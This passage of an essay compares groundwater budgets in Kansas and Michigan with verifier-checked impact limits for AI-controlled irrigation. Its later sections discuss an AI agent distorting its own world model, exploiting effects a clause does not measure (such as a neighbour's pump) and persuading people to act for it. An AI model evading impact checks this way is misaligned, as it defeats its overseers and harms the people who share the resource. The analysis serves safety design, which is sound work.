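The Sheridan 6 area covers 255 square kilometres in the north-west of the state, where the water table had dropped by up to nine metres since 1980. *Unlocking aquifer sustainability through irrigator-driven groundwater conservation* (Orduña Alegría, Zipper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the farmers drew up their own water budget, which the state made binding from 2013. Each farmer may apply 55 inches of water (140 centimetres) per eligible acre over five years, about 20 percent less than before. The budget for the whole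 area is 114,000 acre-feet, or about 140 million cubic metres.

Farmers can pool the allowances of several wells and carry some unused water into the next period. In return, they have to meter their pumps and report every two weeks. Anyone who goes slightly over the five-year allowance pays $1,000 a day. For a larger excess, officials lock the meter and suspend the farmer's water rights for two years.

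The budget worked fairly well. Water use fell by about a quarter compared with earlier years of similar weather. The average decline in the water table slowed from 42.7 centimetres a year in 2002–2012 to 18.3 in 2013–2022, a reduction of 57 percent, although Orduña Alegría and colleagues give it as about 65 percent. Corn growers in the area also had a third more cash flow than their neighbours in the first five years, mostly because pumping less water saved energy. This result is less certain because it is based on 20 reports from inside the area and 11 from outside.

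Lambert, Golden and colleagues (2025), in *The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use*, compared wells inside and outside Sheridan 6 up to 2023. They estimated that the budget cut water use per acre by 16 percent, less than the 23 to 31 percent found in earlier studies. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, because the neighbours adopted a looser budget of their own in 2018. After that, the comparison was between a strict budget and a mild one, and the gap in water use narrowed.

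The aquifer is still falling, however. The farmers based their budget on past pumping, not on how much pumping the aquifer could sustain. The equivalent in the invented example would be cutting each controller from 1 millimetre to 0.8, which would still lower the water table by 0.8 metres a year.

Orduña Alegría and colleagues also expect the decline to speed up again, even if everyone keeps to the budget. Suppose farmers used to pump 100 units of water a year and 56 flowed in, so the aquifer lost 44. When they cut pumping to 75, the loss fell by 57 percent, to 19. But less water is likely to flow in from the surroundings once the area has adjusted to the lower pumping. If the inflow dropped to 45, the loss would rise to 30 with no change in pumping. A pumping budget therefore doesn't determine how far the aquifer falls.

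Similar budgets elsewhere in Kansas have had mixed results. The looser one that the neighbours adopted in 2018 produced no statistically significant reduction in water use, while use in Wichita County fell by an estimated 39.5 percent. A draft plan from the groundwater district there (WKGMD1, 2026) reports that pumping in 2021–2025 was below the level at which the state's geological survey expects the aquifer to begin to stabilise. Another district has proposed a cut of only 10 percent over 25 years, to limit economic hardship for farmers (KCUR, 2026). These areas are too few to show what makes a budget succeed, but a limit close to what people would have used anyway can't achieve much.

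### Taking the aquifer out of the model

So far the world model has included the aquifer. Suppose the designers now leave it out and model only the weather, the soil, the crops and the water that reaches the fields. Let m stand for all of these variables and h for the fall in the water table. Any clause the verifier can check has the form

**C(m) ≤ ε**

where C is some measure of impact. As with the river in the cooling example, a model without the aquifer is compatible with any value of h. The same pumping might lower the water table by 0.1 metres if the rock holds a lot of water and by 3 metres if it holds little. Since m is identical in both cases, a verifier that approves the controllers in one also approves them in the other.

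The argument holds for any choice of C, baseline or ε. It applies equally to a shared budget and to the penalties researchers have tested on AI agents. The only clause that avoids the problem is one that stops the controllers from pumping at all.

Omissions like this are hard to avoid. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that no practical model covers everything relevant in the open world. In one of its examples, designers carefully test a self-driving car's behaviour around pedestrians, but the car splashes them because nobody thought about puddles. The paper adds that a design choice can seem harmless in testing and matter a great deal once many people use the system. A trial of one irrigation controller would lower the water table by a millimetre, which nobody would notice.

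In the cooling example, a limit on pumping also bounded the river's warming, but by an unknown amount. To put a number on the fall in the water table, the designers need an extra assumption about how strongly the aquifer responds to pumping. For example, a hydrologist might establish that pumping 10,000 cubic metres lowers the water table by at most 1 millimetre. If W is the total water pumped in cubic metres, and pumping is the only way the controllers affect the aquifer, then

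**h ≤ (1 mm / 10,000) × W**

and a limit of 3 million cubic metres on W keeps the fall to 0.3 metres. Each controller's share is 3,000 cubic metres.

This protection depends on the accuracy of the hydrologist's figure. If the true response is twice as strong, the water table falls by 0.6 metres although every proof is correct. The figure must therefore be an upper bound that holds even in the driest year, not an average. It also covers only the fall in the water table. Pumping can make groundwater saltier, which would need a separate assumption.

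A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to think of the aquifer before asking a hydrologist about it. For effects nobody has thought of, the designers could only assume that every kind of harm stays in proportion to something they can limit, such as the water, energy or money the system uses. This assumption is plausible for many physical effects, because a controller cannot remove more water than it pumps, but much less plausible for information, since a single short message can cause a panic.

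Since 2009, Michigan has used an online tool to predict how much a large new well will reduce the flow of nearby streams. According to the *2024 Five-Year Program Review Report* from EGLE, the state's environment department, officials keep a running total of these reductions for each small watershed and restrict or refuse new withdrawals once it reaches a limit. This is an effect budget, but it covers only stream flow, not the level of the aquifer. A deep aquifer with little connection to the streams above it could fall a long way without using up the budget.

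In Ottawa County, parts of the aquifer have dropped by as much as 40 feet (12 metres) in 50 years, according to Grand Valley State University. The tool probably did not cause this, since much of the decline happened before 2009. Small wells may also have contributed. The tool covers only pumps that can draw more than 100,000 gallons a day, and *Groundwater Issues in Michigan* (2026), by the advocacy group For Love of Water, notes that many small wells together may use as much water as one large user. But a budget for stream flow did not directly protect the aquifer.

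The state is now filling this gap in the model. *Digging into details of groundwater management* (Pappas, 2026) describes new software, now built into the state's tool, that estimates the fall in groundwater as well as the loss of stream flow. These estimates make it possible to limit the fall, but they don't impose a limit. The legal standard still concerns harm to lakes, rivers and streams, according to the Great Lakes Commission's *Michigan Groundwater Management Summary* (2026).

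### When measurement comes too late

Follow-up can detect an omitted effect without any assumption about how the aquifer responds. Suppose the designers use the first version of the clause, and somebody drills a monitoring well and reads it every month. The controllers lower the water table steadily by 1 metre a year, so the first reading shows a fall of 83 millimetres. That leaves 217 millimetres of the 300-millimetre annual limit for the other eleven months, or about 20 a month. If the controllers cut their pumping by about three-quarters, the aquifer stays within the limit.

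A yearly reading would reveal the problem only after the water table had fallen by the full metre. Monthly readings can also be too slow if the aquifer responds with a delay. If the effect of pumping takes three months to reach the monitoring well, the first month's fall appears in month four. By then the controllers have already caused a fall of

**4 × 83 mm ≈ 333 mm**

and the aquifer will exceed its yearly limit even if they stop at once. In general, measurement prevents the damage only if the delay and the interval between readings are together shorter than the time the system needs to use up the budget. An irrigation system takes months to do this, but an AI system that acts through software could take minutes.

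Someone also has to decide to drill the well. For Love of Water dates the first reports of shortages in Ottawa County to 2007, when household wells ran dry in a new subdivision and salty water from the depleted aquifer was killing farmers' soybeans. The county then commissioned a study. The county's *Scientific Study Results* reports that the first phase, finished in 2013, found that the deep aquifer had been declining for 20 years, so the decline had begun around 1993, some 14 years before its effects drew attention.

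Kansas was better prepared because it had required meters on large wells since the early 1990s and had a network of monitoring wells. When the Sheridan 6 farmers set their budget, they knew how much they were pumping and how fast the water table was falling. A developer could likewise measure a few things outside the world model before the controllers start, including some that nobody expects to change. This would provide a baseline for those things, though it would not catch every change.

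### A regulator and a verifier

Michigan's tool already works somewhat like a verifier. If it predicts a small enough effect, the owner can register the well and start pumping at once, without official review. Owners registered 477 withdrawals this way between January 2022 and June 2023, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Water Withdrawal Program* (2024). Harder cases went to a unit with ten employees, which missed its ten-day deadline in 54 percent of them.

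A verifier with enough computing power would avoid such a backlog. It would also be stricter than many regulators, which is the main advantage of an AI clause over environmental law. Consultants in British Columbia found reasons to dismiss effects that exceeded their own thresholds, but a verifier with a limit of 0.3 metres would reject a plan if it calculated a fall of 0.31 metres.

That advantage depends on trustworthy software. Michigan's officials also used a second tool, which should have produced the same results as the first. In four of the 14 registrations that the auditors reviewed, the two tools gave different answers for identical inputs, by up to 4.7 million gallons a year (about 18,000 cubic metres). One of the four was in an area close to its limit. The staff could not find the cause and kept using both tools. Anyone in the unit with access to a shared drive could potentially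 change the second tool's code, and changes were not logged. The department accepted the criticism and has since restricted access. A guaranteed-safe AI design should do better, because a small separate program can check each proof.

A verifier also can't prevent its designers from excusing some impact before it runs. When Michigan set up its accounts in 2009, some watersheds were already in the worst of the tool's four zones. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 324.32706e* (2008) generally reset their accounts to the start of the second-worst zone, so part of the earlier depletion no longer counted. AI designers could similarly excuse impact by choosing a generous baseline.

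An AI specification could also improve on the law in enforcement after approval. The auditors rated Michigan's monitoring "not sufficient". Officials never compared owners' reported water use with the approved amounts, and 542 owners filed no report in fiscal year 2023. Six owners ignored two violation notices, and the state did not escalate enforcement against any of them. A developer could instead build the limit into the pump, so that the pump shuts off when the controller has used its share.

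AI compares less favourably when the system itself looks for ways round the clause. A farmer may under-report water use but cannot change the state's model. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI agent measuring its impact with its own world model has an incentive to distort that model until its plans seem harmless. The verifier should therefore use a separate model that the agent cannot alter.

Even with a separate model, the agent can search for effects that the clause doesn't measure. In the irrigation example, a controller that has used up its share could order water from a neighbour's old pump, which draws on the same aquifer but isn't in the budget. It could also persuade the farmer to drill another well. Naiff and Goel note that an agent can evade some impact measures by convincing people to act for it.

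Suppose one plan in a million exploits a gap of this kind. A human developer who considers ten plans has a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of finding one. For a system that searches ten million plans, the chance is

**1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995**

and the system will choose that plan if it produces a better harvest. Regulators usually have months or years to notice that developers are using a loophole, while 1,000 controllers with the same software could all start using it on the same day. Evidence from environmental law about how often people exploit a gap is therefore likely to understate how often an optimiser would.

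Environmental law also has people who can object to effects that no model includes. The farmers in Ottawa County could see that their soybeans were dying without a model that included salt. According to EGLE's *Water Conservation and Efficiency Program Annual Assessment* (2025), Michigan also warns other water users when an area approaches its limit. The warning gives them a chance to get involved before the water runs short. A verifier can't respond to dead soybeans unless the specification covers them.

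Designers could give people outside the company the power to stop the controllers over an effect that the specification does not mention. But discretion can also let people excuse harm, as happened in the British Columbia assessments. One solution is to let outsiders stop an approved plan but not approve one that the verifier has rejected. Some of their objections would be mistaken, and farmers could lose a crop if their water were wrongly stopped for a few weeks in a dry summer, so the designers would also need a quick way to review each stop.
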